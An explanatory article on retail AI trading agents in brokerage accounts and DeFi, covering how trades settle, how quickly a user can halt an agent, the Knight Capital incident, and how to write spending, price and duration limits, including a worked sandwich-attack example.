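# Trading agents that act faster than their users: setting limits in advance and stopping them, in brokerage accounts and in DeFi

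## How a trade goes from decision to settlement, in a brokerage account and on a blockchain

A trading agent is software that chooses and submits trades for a user, the person or firm whose money it trades, without asking before each one. Banks and hedge funds have used such programs for decades. In 2026 brokers and crypto exchanges began offering them to ordinary customers, often with a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) choosing the trades. An agent can submit a trade before its user has seen the price that prompted it, so the user's control depends largely on rules set in advance, and otherwise on how late someone can still stop a trade.

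### Instruction, policy and intent

Robinhood, a US broker used mostly through a phone app, publishes sample instructions for agents. One, in its *Agentic Trading overview*, is to buy $100 of an example stock, ROAR, every time its price falls 2% or more in a day.

Suppose a user gives an agent that instruction and adds three rules that a computer can check: buy only ROAR, spend at most $100 on an order, and place at most one order a day. These rules are the policy. The intent is what the user wants, stated or not, which here might be to build up a holding in a sound company while its shares are cheap. Then ROAR's financial statements turn out to be false, and the price falls 5% a day for ten trading days. The agent buys $100 of shares each day, spending $1,000 in total. Every purchase follows the policy, but the user would not have wanted the later ones.

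FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists agents that go beyond what a user intended as a new risk in its 2026 oversight report, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The ROAR purchases are an awkward example of this risk because the agent did exactly what the user told it to do, and no policy check would have caught them.

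A fixed algorithm could carry out the ROAR instruction with a few lines of code that compare the current price with yesterday's close and send the order if the price has fallen by 2% or more. The same prices always produce the same order, so the user can test the rule on past data before trusting it with money. A language-model agent instead plans its own steps. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain, which leaves the agent to decide which news to read, which companies qualify, how much of each to buy and when it has finished. Its answers can also differ between runs on identical input, because the model samples its output (Algithami, 2026, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*).

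AI models given the same instructions can trade at very different rates. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the start-up Nof1. Eight leading models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests with different conditions, each starting with $10,000 per contest. Under the same prompt, xAI's Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418, or roughly 140 per trading day. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Bloomberg calls such contests far from academically rigorous, and the two counts compare different models rather than repeated runs of one. Still, a user can work out from a fixed rule how often it could trade, whereas a plain-language instruction may leave that to the model unless the user's policy caps the number of trades.

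### The path through a brokerage account

Say ROAR closed yesterday at $50 and now trades at $48.90, a fall of 2.2%. The agent finds this out by asking the broker for a quote. At Robinhood, it uses a fixed set of commands, listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. One command fetches quotes, another simulates an order and returns warnings, another places the order, and another cancels an open order. If the user has told the agent to act without approval, it can place the order without confirmation from anyone.

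The broker then checks that the account has enough money and that the stock is open for trading, and it can reject an order whose size or price looks like a mistake. Checks that can block an order before it goes out are called pre-trade controls. An order that passes goes either to an exchange, where a computer matches offers to buy with offers to sell, or to a trading firm that fills it directly. Small customers' orders in US shares often go to a trading firm.

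How long an order stays open depends on its type. A market order fills at the best price available, normally almost at once. A limit order sets the worst price the user will accept and may stay open for hours. During that time, the user or the agent can cancel any unfilled part.

Once the order matches, the trade binds the user. Settlement, when money and shares change hands, follows one business day later for US stocks. The user has no right to withdraw during that day, although an exchange can annul some plainly mistaken trades under its own rules.

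Switching off an agent does not cancel orders it has already sent. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of terms for employees who tested an agent before its release, pausing or disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel any order that Robinhood has already received. Customer terms may be worded differently. At other brokers too, stopping an agent and cancelling its open orders are separate actions, and a user in a hurry may well do only one.

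### The path on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers maintain together, adding new transactions in batches called blocks. Programs on the chain, called smart contracts, hold assets and apply their rules automatically. Trading and lending through these programs is called decentralised finance, or DeFi, and needs no broker. The user's assets are held at an address controlled by a key, which is a secret number. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and uses it to sign transactions. Each signature is a mathematical proof that the key's holder authorised that particular transaction.

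Suppose the agent has 100 USDC, a token designed to be worth a dollar, and is to buy ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It first reads prices from liquidity pools, which are smart contracts that hold two or more assets and set prices by formula. In a common two-asset design, the product of the balances stays constant, ignoring fees. A small pool with 10,000 USDC and 5 ether has a product of 50,000 and a quoted price of 2,000 USDC per ether. At that price, 100 USDC would buy 0.05 ether. But paying in 100 USDC raises the USDC balance to 10,100, so the ether balance has to fall to 50,000 / 10,100 = 4.9505, and the buyer receives 0.0495 ether. The buyer gets about 1% less than at the quoted price because the trade itself moves the price.

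The agent compares pools and builds a route, the sequence of pools the trade will go through. The route may pass through a third token if that is cheaper. The agent then simulates the transaction by running it against the current state of the chain without sending it. The simulation can go out of date within seconds, so the agent also writes a minimum output into the transaction, and the trade fails if it would return less. With a minimum of 0.049 ether, for example, the contract cancels the whole trade if another buyer's 100 USDC reaches the pool first and the agent's 100 USDC would then return only about 0.0485 ether. The user keeps the USDC but still pays the network fee.

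The agent then signs the transaction. Algithami calls authorisation on a blockchain a bearer asset because whoever has the key has the assets, whereas an operator can restrict or withdraw an ordinary software login. An agent that holds the user's full key can sign without anyone's consent, while one with a session key can act only within set rules. The model's output varies from run to run, but once a transaction is signed, the chain executes it exactly as written, including any errors the model made.

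The agent now broadcasts the signed transaction to the network, where it usually waits in public view until the computer assembling the next block picks it up. During the wait the user can try to cancel it. On Ethereum every transaction from an account carries a sequence number, and only one transaction with a given number can take effect. The user can therefore send a harmless transaction with the same number and a higher fee, which cancels the trade if it takes effect first. Other traders can also see the waiting transaction, and some profit by placing their own trades just before and just after it, so Algithami advises treating the public queue as hostile.

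Once the transaction is in a block, the contract has either carried out the trade completely or rejected it. If it succeeds, the USDC and the ether change hands in that same step, so there is no later settlement date. The network can still replace the block with a competing one until a point called finality. Someone who regrets the trade cannot use this time to undo it, because users cannot ask the network to drop a block.

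| Step | Who can still stop the trade, and how |
|---|---|
| Brokerage: the agent chooses a trade | The user, by disconnecting the agent or changing its instruction |
| Brokerage: preview and approval, if switched on | The user, by refusing |
| Brokerage: the broker's checks | The broker, by rejecting the order |
| Brokerage: the order is open in the market | The user or the agent, by cancelling the unfilled part |
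| Brokerage: the order matches | Nobody on the user's side: stopping ends here |
| Brokerage: settlement | Nobody on the user's side |
| Blockchain: reading prices, building a route, simulating | The user, by halting the agent; the agent's own software, by dropping a trade that fails in simulation |
| Blockchain: signing | Whoever controls the key, by withholding the signature |
| Blockchain: broadcast and waiting | The user, by getting a replacement into a block first |
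| Blockchain: inclusion in a block | The smart contract, if the return falls below the minimum output: stopping ends here |
| Blockchain: finality | Nobody |

In a brokerage account, the broker checks the agent's orders before they reach the market. On a blockchain, there is no such check unless the user sets one up, by limiting the key or by placing the assets behind a contract with its own rules. The agent will often also have chosen the minimum output, which is the last safeguard in DeFi.

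### What was on offer by late 2026

Public, a US brokerage, made the first of the year's launches on 31 March. According to Public (2026), its Agents monitor markets, move money and place trades on the user's specific instructions. The company says they make no independent decisions. Most of the examples in the launch text, in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, read like fixed rules written in English, such as moving anything above $20,000 in a checking account into bonds, or buying a group of stocks when one moving average crosses another. A looser example has the agent buy a put option (which gains value when the market falls) once a volatility index reaches 25. It does not specify the option's strike price, its expiry date or the number of contracts, so somebody or something has to choose them.

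Users must approve an agent on Public.com before it goes live, and the agent runs inside the company's own system without passing credentials to outsiders, according to AiNews' *Public.com Launches AI Investing Agents*. Users approve the agent's whole plan at the start rather than each trade. They can also read activity logs and pause, change or stop an agent at any time, according to ChatAI's *Public Debuts AI-Powered Trading Agents for Retail Investors* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the press release.

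Robinhood took a more open approach on 27 May, when it launched Agentic Trading. Customers connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems operate other software. The agent trades only with money that the customer has moved into a separate account, but it can read positions, balances and order history across all the customer's Robinhood accounts. At the launch, Robinhood (2026) promised a notification of every trade and a button that disconnects the agent. Robinhood does not supervise or audit these agents, and it warns in its disclosures that their strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

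The service covered only shares at first. According to Finder, a product-comparison site, it had added options and crypto by mid-November, but agents could not place options orders that combine several contracts, or transfer, stake or lend crypto. The service was still rolling out the setting for approving each trade to customers with outside agents, so some of them could not turn it on yet.

At the end of September, Robinhood (2026) announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside the app with a model chosen from a list. The user approves each trade by default but can turn approval off at any time. Another feature, Loops, would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed it as coming soon at the end of October. By the September announcement, over 150,000 customers had opened agentic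 accounts, and agents were calling Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. These calls include looking up quotes and balances, so they are a poor measure of how often the agents trade. Finder later counted about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades, or some $8,000 per customer.

Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, followed on 11 June with Coinbase for Agents. According to Finder, Coinbase built the product around limits that the user sets on trade size and spending, and compared it to handing over a gift card instead of the whole account. Of the three companies' controls, these limits are the closest to a policy as the term is used here, because software can check every order against them while the user is asleep. For Robinhood customers who use an outside agent, the most reliable cap is the amount they have paid into the account. The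 decentralised exchanges PancakeSwap and Uniswap had released tools for agents in March.

### The view from professional desks

Professional traders have been slower than these retail customers to let agents place orders. The traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said in November 2026 that they expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

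A Barclays survey of 410 credit investors, reported in June in Bloomberg's *AI Isn’t Replacing Credit Hedge Fund Traders Yet, Barclays Says*, fits that picture. In the survey, 77% of hedge funds, 84% of long-only managers and 88% of asset owners said AI plays a limited role in their trading and execution. They use it mainly for research. Much credit business still runs through dealers who know each other, so the survey may understate how ready other desks, particularly those trading shares, are to use AI in trading.

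Michael Roberts, who heads corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, thinks agents could be trading bonds at Wall Street banks within a couple of years, according to Gestión's October article *La IA avanza en el mercado de bonos*. He adds that experienced traders will have to stay involved to keep the agents under control. In June, the bond-trading platform LTX gave its BondGPT application an agent that can create orders and start trades on a human trader's behalf, but only through actions defined in advance.

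## Working out whether a person could step in in time

Whether a user can stop an agent in time depends on how fast the agent commits money and how long the user takes to halt it. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate:

> exposure before a halt = money put at risk per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to send the stop + time for the stop to take effect)

Exposure means the money the agent has committed by the time it stops. The loss is usually smaller, since shares the user didn't want are still worth something. Exposure cannot exceed what the account holds plus what it lets the agent borrow.

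### Measuring each part

The user needs to calculate the money put at risk per second from the fastest pace the policy allows, because an agent that spends $3,000 in a normal month might spend it all in one bad morning. If the policy caps both the size of an order and the number of orders per hour, multiplying the two caps gives the most the agent can commit in an hour. Without caps, the user can look up the agent's busiest hour so far, but a later hour could be busier. Sales count as well as purchases, and an open order counts in full until it fills or the user cancels it.

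The time to notice runs from the first unwanted trade until the user realises that something is wrong. A notification helps only once the user reads it, but under the terms Robinhood gave its employee testers, a notice counts as received as soon as Robinhood sends it. To measure the delay, a user can ask a friend to send test messages at unannounced times, day and night, for two weeks and record how long each reply takes. The slowest replies matter most, since an agent can go wrong at any hour.

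Even a user who reads every notification may not notice the problem for days. Each ROAR purchase looks right when the message arrives, and the user realises the mistake only on learning that the financial statements were false. Test messages cannot measure this delay, so the estimate is more reliable for malfunctions than for unwanted trades that the policy allows.

The time to decide covers working out what the agent is doing and whether stopping it would make things worse. Stopping an agent halfway through replacing one holding with another, for example, could leave the user with neither. A rule such as "stop first and find out why afterwards" removes most of this delay but causes some unnecessary halts.

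To send the stop, a user has to unlock a phone, log in and find the right button, and they can practise these steps and time them with a stopwatch. The stop then needs time to take effect. Orders already on their way can still fill, and a cancellation can reach the exchange too late. On a blockchain, a stop that requires a transaction works only once a block includes it, which can take longer when the network is busy. A user can measure this delay by stopping the agent while it has a small order open and noting when the last trade goes through.

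Suppose an agent buys $100 of a crypto token at a time, in a market that never closes. If the account holds enough money, the agent could spend roughly these amounts before a halt:

| Agent's pace | User at a screen, 2 minutes to halt | User in a meeting, 2 hours | User asleep, 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order a day | $100 at most | $100 at most | $100 at most |
| One order every 3 minutes | $100 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
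| One order a minute | $200 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| One order a second | $12,000 | $720,000 | $2,880,000 |

Whether the user is awake hardly matters for the agent that trades once a day, but for the one that trades every minute, the user's absence matters far more than how fast they can press the button.

### How fast agents and people act

The fastest traders are firms whose computers exploit tiny price differences. When a share's price moves on one exchange, offers on other exchanges are briefly out of date, and these firms race to trade against them before their owners can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, timed such races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only the winners, so they used the exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample had 2.2 billion messages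 from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A typical large UK share had 537 races a day, about one a minute.

A language-model agent is far too slow to win these races, and it can lose money in them. If it leaves a limit order open while it reads the news, a faster firm can fill that order at an old price before the agent's cancellation arrives. The average race was worth only about £2, so this is a minor cost for most users. A user's own cancellation can fail for the same reason, however promptly they send it.

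A language model usually takes seconds to reach a decision, and longer if it reads several documents first. Across all four Alpha Arena contests, the busiest model traded about once every three minutes while the US stock market was open. Robinhood's employee testers could schedule tasks to run as often as every minute, and each run could place several trades.

A person needs at least a second to recognise something and react, according to Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*. That figure applies only to someone already looking at the screen. A user who did nothing else all day could probably keep up with an agent that trades every three minutes, but that would defeat most of the purpose of having the agent. Even a slow agent can make many trades while the user is at lunch or asleep.

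These speeds support Robinhood's warning about stopping agents in real time, yet the company makes customers responsible for checking that the agent is working as intended. Its disconnect button can reduce the time needed to send a stop to a few seconds, but it doesn't help during the hours when the user isn't watching.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a trading program went wrong at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. People at the firm were watching, but they still took 45 minutes to stop it. The trouble began nine years earlier, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order setting out the findings of the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying those findings.

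Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg still worked. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

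In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing Knight staff about an error called "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting switched on Power Peg.

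In the next 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies, which it would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Four million orders in 2,700 seconds is about 1,500 a second. This rate is approximate because the SEC's press release describes the 4 million as orders, while its detailed findings describe them as completed trades. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but that figure is even rougher. Knight realised the loss on positions it still held when the router stopped, so the total depended partly on the prices at which it closed them. The pace also changed during the 45 minutes, and Knight's own trading moved prices.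 In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

The size of the positions is a better measure of exposure. They totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but the limit could not block orders. At the average pace, the positions would have passed it in about a second, too fast for anyone to enforce it by hand. A person who stopped the router after one minute would still have prevented most of the damage, because the positions would have been around $150 million.

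Nobody at Knight Capital stepped in in time, although senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. Much of the delay after that came from deciding what to do. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so orders reaching those servers activated the old Power Peg code there too.

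The SEC found several checks missing:

- The router did not compare the orders it sent out with the customer orders that had come in.
- Knight had no procedure for halting the router when its activity became abnormal.
- No firm-wide limit on capital could block new orders automatically.
- The main risk screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. It also lagged when trading was heavy.
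- Knight did not require a second technician to check new code on the router.
- Staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight did have an automatic shutdown elsewhere, for certain strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first charges under a rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

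Knight's router malfunctioned and kept trading after the customers' orders were complete. Comparing the orders that went into the router with the orders that came out would have exposed the fault. The same check would not reveal a problem with an agent that buys exactly what its policy allows, but in a company the user no longer trusts.

### Price swings that end within two seconds

Sometimes the market itself moves too fast for anyone to step in. Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched millisecond price records of many stocks from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by at least 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, according to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), an average of at least a dozen per trading day across the sample. Johnson and colleagues thought that trading programs were reacting to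 one another in a market too fast for people to take part in.

The number of mini flash crashes is better established than their cause. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 of them in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60%, a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5%, so most of the swing could have come from one trader, human or machine. The data were timed only to the second, so the sequence of events is less certain. Even so, a very fast price swing is weak evidence that algorithms caused it.

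Later data suggest that these events are more likely when few people are offering to trade near the current price. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. A third of the 2021 events fell on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares during a wave of forced buying, so the two totals are weak evidence of a trend. In both years the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the swings began. Many events came just after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00.

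For someone using an agent, the timing of a swing matters more than its cause. Suppose ROAR closed yesterday at $50 and now trades at $49.20, down 1.6%. A swing of 0.8% takes it to about $48.81, which is 2.4% below the close and enough to trigger the agent's instruction to buy. If the agent is fast enough, it buys during the swing, perhaps at a higher price if its order arrives as the price rebounds. In the events that Braun and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the swings had almost reversed after a single trade, while about 30% had barely reversed after dozens. Nobody could tell the two kinds apart in time to intervene. A limit set beforehand on the price the agent may pay would still cap what it pays.

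### Slowing the agent, or the market

Few ordinary users need an agent that reacts within seconds. Someone who adjusts a retirement portfolio once a month will usually lose little by spreading the trades over a day, and can set the agent's software to leave an hour between orders. At $100 an order, an agent at that pace could spend about $800 while its user slept for eight hours, compared with $48,000 at one order a minute. The drawback is that the agent may be too slow when the user wants to get out of a falling investment quickly. A user worried about this could slow only purchases, though the agent might then sell something by mistake.

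A delay protects the user only if someone looks at the account before the delay ends. Waiting half an hour before each trade gives a user at a desk time to object, but does not help one who is asleep.

Exchanges could slow all traders at once. They normally process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who gets a trade. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes collecting orders and matching them together in an auction, for example every tenth of a second. Everyone who trades in an auction gets the same price, and arriving slightly before a rival no longer wins the trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending races to trade first would cut by 17% what investors pay through the gap between buying and selling prices.

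In a letter to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim predicted that auctions would probably make markets deeper and so less prone to very fast price swings. Their prediction fits what Henrichs and colleagues found about thin markets.

Auctions a tenth of a second apart would not give a user time to intervene. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes such intervals as "very fast, but a long time for a computer". Ten auctions would pass in the second that a person needs to react, and Knight's router could have sent faulty orders into 27,000 auctions in 45 minutes. The auctions would have to be minutes or hours apart for a person to step in, and investors would have to wait that long to trade.

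### When a limit has to exist beforehand

A user needs a limit set in advance if the agent could make a single trade larger than the user could accept as unwanted, because that trade may be complete before anyone can react. The user also needs one if the agent could commit more than the user could accept in unwanted trades between the first such trade and a halt, allowing for the user's longest likely absence.

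The second amount also determines how fast the agent should be allowed to trade. Suppose a user could accept $500 of unwanted trades and may be out of reach for ten hours. The agent may then commit at most $50 an hour on average, or one $100 order every two hours. If the strategy has to trade faster, the user can keep only $500 in the account, with no borrowing, or arrange for someone else to keep watch.

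A user may take days or weeks to notice trades that follow the policy but go against their intent, and nobody can estimate that delay well. A cap on total spending is safer for such trades because it works even if the user never notices them. A $300 cap on ROAR would have stopped the agent after its third purchase, even if the user still believed the company's financial statements.

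## Writing the limits: size, price, route and duration

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can commit. It does not affect what the agent buys, the price it gets or how long it keeps trading, so a policy needs further rules for those.

### Turning an instruction into rules

Suppose a user moves $10,000 into a crypto account and tells an agent, "Build up some ether over the next month. Buy when it looks cheap, and don't pay silly prices." No program can check a trade against that instruction, so the user has to replace the vague phrases with names, numbers and dates. "Some ether" becomes a permitted asset and a maximum amount, "the next month" becomes an expiry date, and "silly prices" becomes the largest acceptable gap between the price quoted and the price paid.

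"Looks cheap" is harder to specify. The user could replace it with a fixed trigger, such as a fall of 5% in a day, but would then hardly need a language model. If the user keeps the phrase, the agent decides what counts as cheap, and the policy can only limit the damage from its bad decisions.

The rules also have to cover the steps the agent takes to reach its goal. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the question in delegated finance is whether every step with economic consequences stayed within the user's mandate. An agent told to acquire ether could borrow to buy more of it, trade through an obscure token because that route looks slightly cheaper, or buy a derivative that tracks ether's price. A policy that allows only listed actions rules these out, even if the user never thought of them.

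Algithami proposes a standard format for stating such goals, called a Transaction Intent Schema, so that different systems would interpret them in the same way. The user would still have to choose the numbers. For the $10,000 account, they might be these:

| Rule | In this example | What it prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets and venues | Ether and USDC, in two named pools | Purchases of unknown tokens, trades in tiny pools | Ether bought for a bad reason |
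| Cap per trade | $500 | A misplaced decimal point | Any number of $500 trades |
| Cap per day | $2,000 of purchases | A burst of buying while the user is away | Another $2,000 tomorrow |
| Total exposure | No cap yet | The whole account ending up in ether | A loss of everything below the cap |
| Leverage | No borrowing, no derivatives | Losses larger than the account | The loss of the account itself |
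| Price bound | At most 1% below the quoted price | Trades that return far too little | A fair price for a falling asset |
| Trade frequency | Ten trades a day | Hundreds of tiny trades that run up fees | A few bad trades every day |
| Expiry date | 30 days from now | Trading by an agent the user has forgotten | Anything the other rules allow until then |

Under the price bound, a trade must return at least 99% of what it would at the quoted price. The quoted price is the market price for a small trade, before the agent's own trade has moved it.

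A cap on each trade does little without a cap on the daily total. Knight Capital's router traded only about 100 shares per order, so a limit on order size would have let nearly all of its 4 million orders through. The daily cap should cover purchases in any 24-hour period, because an allowance that renews at midnight would let an agent spend $2,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $2,000 two minutes later.

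An exposure cap can count what the agent paid for its holdings or what they are worth now. Suppose the cap is $4,000, and ether halves in price after the agent has bought $4,000 of it. If the cap counts current value, the agent may then buy another $2,000, and after three halvings it could have spent the entire $10,000. If the cap counts cost, the agent has to stop at $4,000 however far the price falls.

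If all of an agent's authority expires after 30 days, it can no longer sell what it has bought. The user could let it sell, but not buy, for another week, or take over the holdings on the last day.

### What the example policy can lose

A $500 purchase under the 1% price bound must return ether worth at least $495 at the quoted price. Bad execution can therefore cost at most $5 per purchase and $20 per day, excluding network fees.

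A fall in ether's price can cost the user far more than bad execution. At $2,000 a day, the agent can put the whole $10,000 into ether in five days, losing at most $100 to bad execution. If ether then falls 30%, the user loses about $3,000. The price bound does not prevent this loss because the agent bought every token at a fair price for that day. A user who could accept losing $2,000 if ether halves would need to cap total exposure at $4,000.

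The $20 covers purchases only. An agent that buys $2,000 of ether and sells it again each day can lose up to 1% on each trade, or $40 a day. Over the 30 days of the policy, it could lose $1,200 even if ether's price never changes. A cap of $10,000 on all purchases during the month would limit this loss to about $200, because the agent could not spend the proceeds of its sales on more ether after reaching the cap.

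### How trade size changes the price

In DeFi, the sizes of the trade and the pool largely determine whether the trade can meet a price bound. Without fees, the pool formula described earlier is x · y = k, where x and y are the two balances and k is constant.

Take a pool with 1,000 ETH (ether) and 3,000,000 USDC. The quoted price is 3,000 USDC per ETH, and k is 3,000,000,000. A buyer who pays in 30,000 USDC raises the USDC balance to 3,030,000. The ETH balance must fall to 3,000,000,000 / 3,030,000 = 990.10, so the buyer receives 9.90 ETH. At the quoted price, 30,000 USDC would have bought 10 ETH. For any payment d:

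> ETH received = 1,000 × d / (3,000,000 + d)
>
> shortfall against the quoted price = d / (3,000,000 + d)

| USDC paid | ETH at the quoted price | ETH received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.16667 | 0.16664 | 0.02% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 9.90 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 100 | 90.9 | 9% |
| 3,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

By the same formula, the pool must hold at least 99 times as much USDC as the buyer pays in to keep the shortfall within 1%, so a $500 trade needs a pool with at least 49,500 USDC. In the pool with 10,000 USDC described earlier, that trade would return 4.8% less than the quoted price implies, and the policy would block it.

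Pools also charge fees. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives the formula for Uniswap, which took 0.3% of the amount paid in. With that fee, the 30,000 USDC would buy 9.87 ETH, about 1.3% less than at the quoted price. The user has to decide whether the 1% includes the fee. If it does, the largest trade within the limit in this pool is about 21,300 USDC.

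A price bound on each trade may not prevent a large loss spread over many trades. Suppose an agent with a much larger budget makes 100 purchases of 30,000 USDC in quick succession, and nobody else trades. Ignoring fees, each purchase returns at most 1% less ether than it would at the pool's price just before the trade. Yet together the purchases return 500 ETH for 3,000,000 USDC, the same as a single trade of that size. Normally other traders would sell ether into the pool once it became expensive there, bringing the price back down, but they need time to do so. A minimum gap between trades therefore helps, as does comparing each price with the price on other exchanges.

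### Minimum output and the quote behind it

To apply the price bound on a blockchain, the agent turns it into a minimum output. At 3,000 USDC per ETH, 500 USDC should buy 0.1667 ETH, so a minimum output of 0.165 ETH allows a shortfall of about 1%.

A limit price based on a quote protects the user only if the quote is sound. On 12 March 2026, a user swapped $50.4 million of a dollar-linked token for AAVE, the token of the lending service Aave, and received about $36,000 worth. The order went through CoW Swap, where outside firms called solvers compete to fill trades. Three solvers gave quotes, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026). The best would have returned $5–6 million, a loss of about 90%. But CoW Swap's quote checker had an outdated limit on how much computation a trade could use, so it rejected the better quotes.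 The one that passed offered about 329 AAVE, and the system used it to set the order's limit price. The 324 AAVE that the user received, according to CryptoPotato's *What Happens When You Ignore Slippage?*, was less than 2% below the quote.

The final pool held only about $73,000 in total. If half of that was AAVE, then under the pool formula a $50 million trade would take nearly all the AAVE, or about $36,500 worth. The user received close to that amount.

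In its account of the loss, Aave distinguished the effect of an illiquid market, which was already in the quote, from slippage, a price change after the quote. yyctrader reports in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* that the quoted price was already 99.9% below the expected market value. A minimum output set 1% below such a quote limits slippage but permits nearly the whole loss. The agent should therefore calculate the minimum output from a market price that does not depend on the size of its trade. The user had also seen a warning of the 99.9% shortfall and ticked a box to accept it, and an agent allowed to tick such boxes could do the same.

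The outside price can also be wrong. Two days earlier, Aave had misconfigured a price feed, which led to about $26 million of unfair forced sales across 34 accounts. A cautious policy would compare two independent prices and block the trade if they differ by more than, say, 2%.

Quotes also go out of date. Suppose the agent sends its $500 purchase with a network fee so low that the transaction waits for hours, while ether falls from $3,000 to $2,700. The $500 should now buy 0.185 ETH, but the contract will still accept 0.165. A bot that manipulates the price could cost the user up to about $54 instead of $5. The $20 limit on a day's execution loss therefore holds only while quotes are current.

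A deadline solves most of this problem. The agent writes an expiry time into the transaction, and the exchange's contract rejects the trade after that. On Ethereum, two minutes usually leaves room for several blocks. The policy should also limit how old the quote can be when the agent signs, since the price may be out of date if a language model reads three news articles between fetching it and using it.

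With a fresh quote, the price bound can often be much tighter than 1%. In four Uniswap pools in January 2021, Heimbach and Wattenhofer found that the price changed by less than 0.02% on average from one block to the next, or about every 13 seconds. Occasional jumps are larger than the average, and other pools may be more volatile, but 1% is a loose bound for a small trade in a large pool.

### Sandwich attacks

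Anyone who sees a waiting transaction can read its minimum output and work out the worst price the user will accept. A bot can then carry out a sandwich attack, buying the same token just before the user does, which raises the price, and selling it just after.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer work through an example. A pool holds 100 of token X and 100 of token Y and charges a 0.3% fee. A user pays in 10 X, expects 9.066 Y and will accept 1% less:

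1. The bot pays in 0.529 X and receives 0.524 Y.
2. The user's trade goes through at the worse price and returns 8.975 Y, the least the user would accept.
3. The bot sells its 0.524 Y for 0.635 X, a profit of 0.106 X before network fees.

The trade stayed within the user's limit, but the bot took everything that limit allowed. Heimbach and Wattenhofer prove that, in their model, the bot's profit can't exceed the user's loss. On a $500 purchase with a 1% price limit, the bot can make at most about $5, before paying two network fees and the pool's fee on both of its trades.

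In a large pool, those fees make the attack unprofitable. To worsen the price by 1% in the pool with 3,000,000 USDC, a bot would have to buy about $15,000 of ether and sell it again. The 0.3% fee on each trade would total about $90, for a gain of $5 or less. Heimbach and Wattenhofer's formulas imply that an attack can be profitable only if the user's trade exceeds about 0.3% of the pool's balance of the token paid in, which is about $9,000 in this pool. A $500 trade becomes a possible target once the pool holds less than about 166,000 USDC. Pools with lower fees need to be larger to give the same protection.

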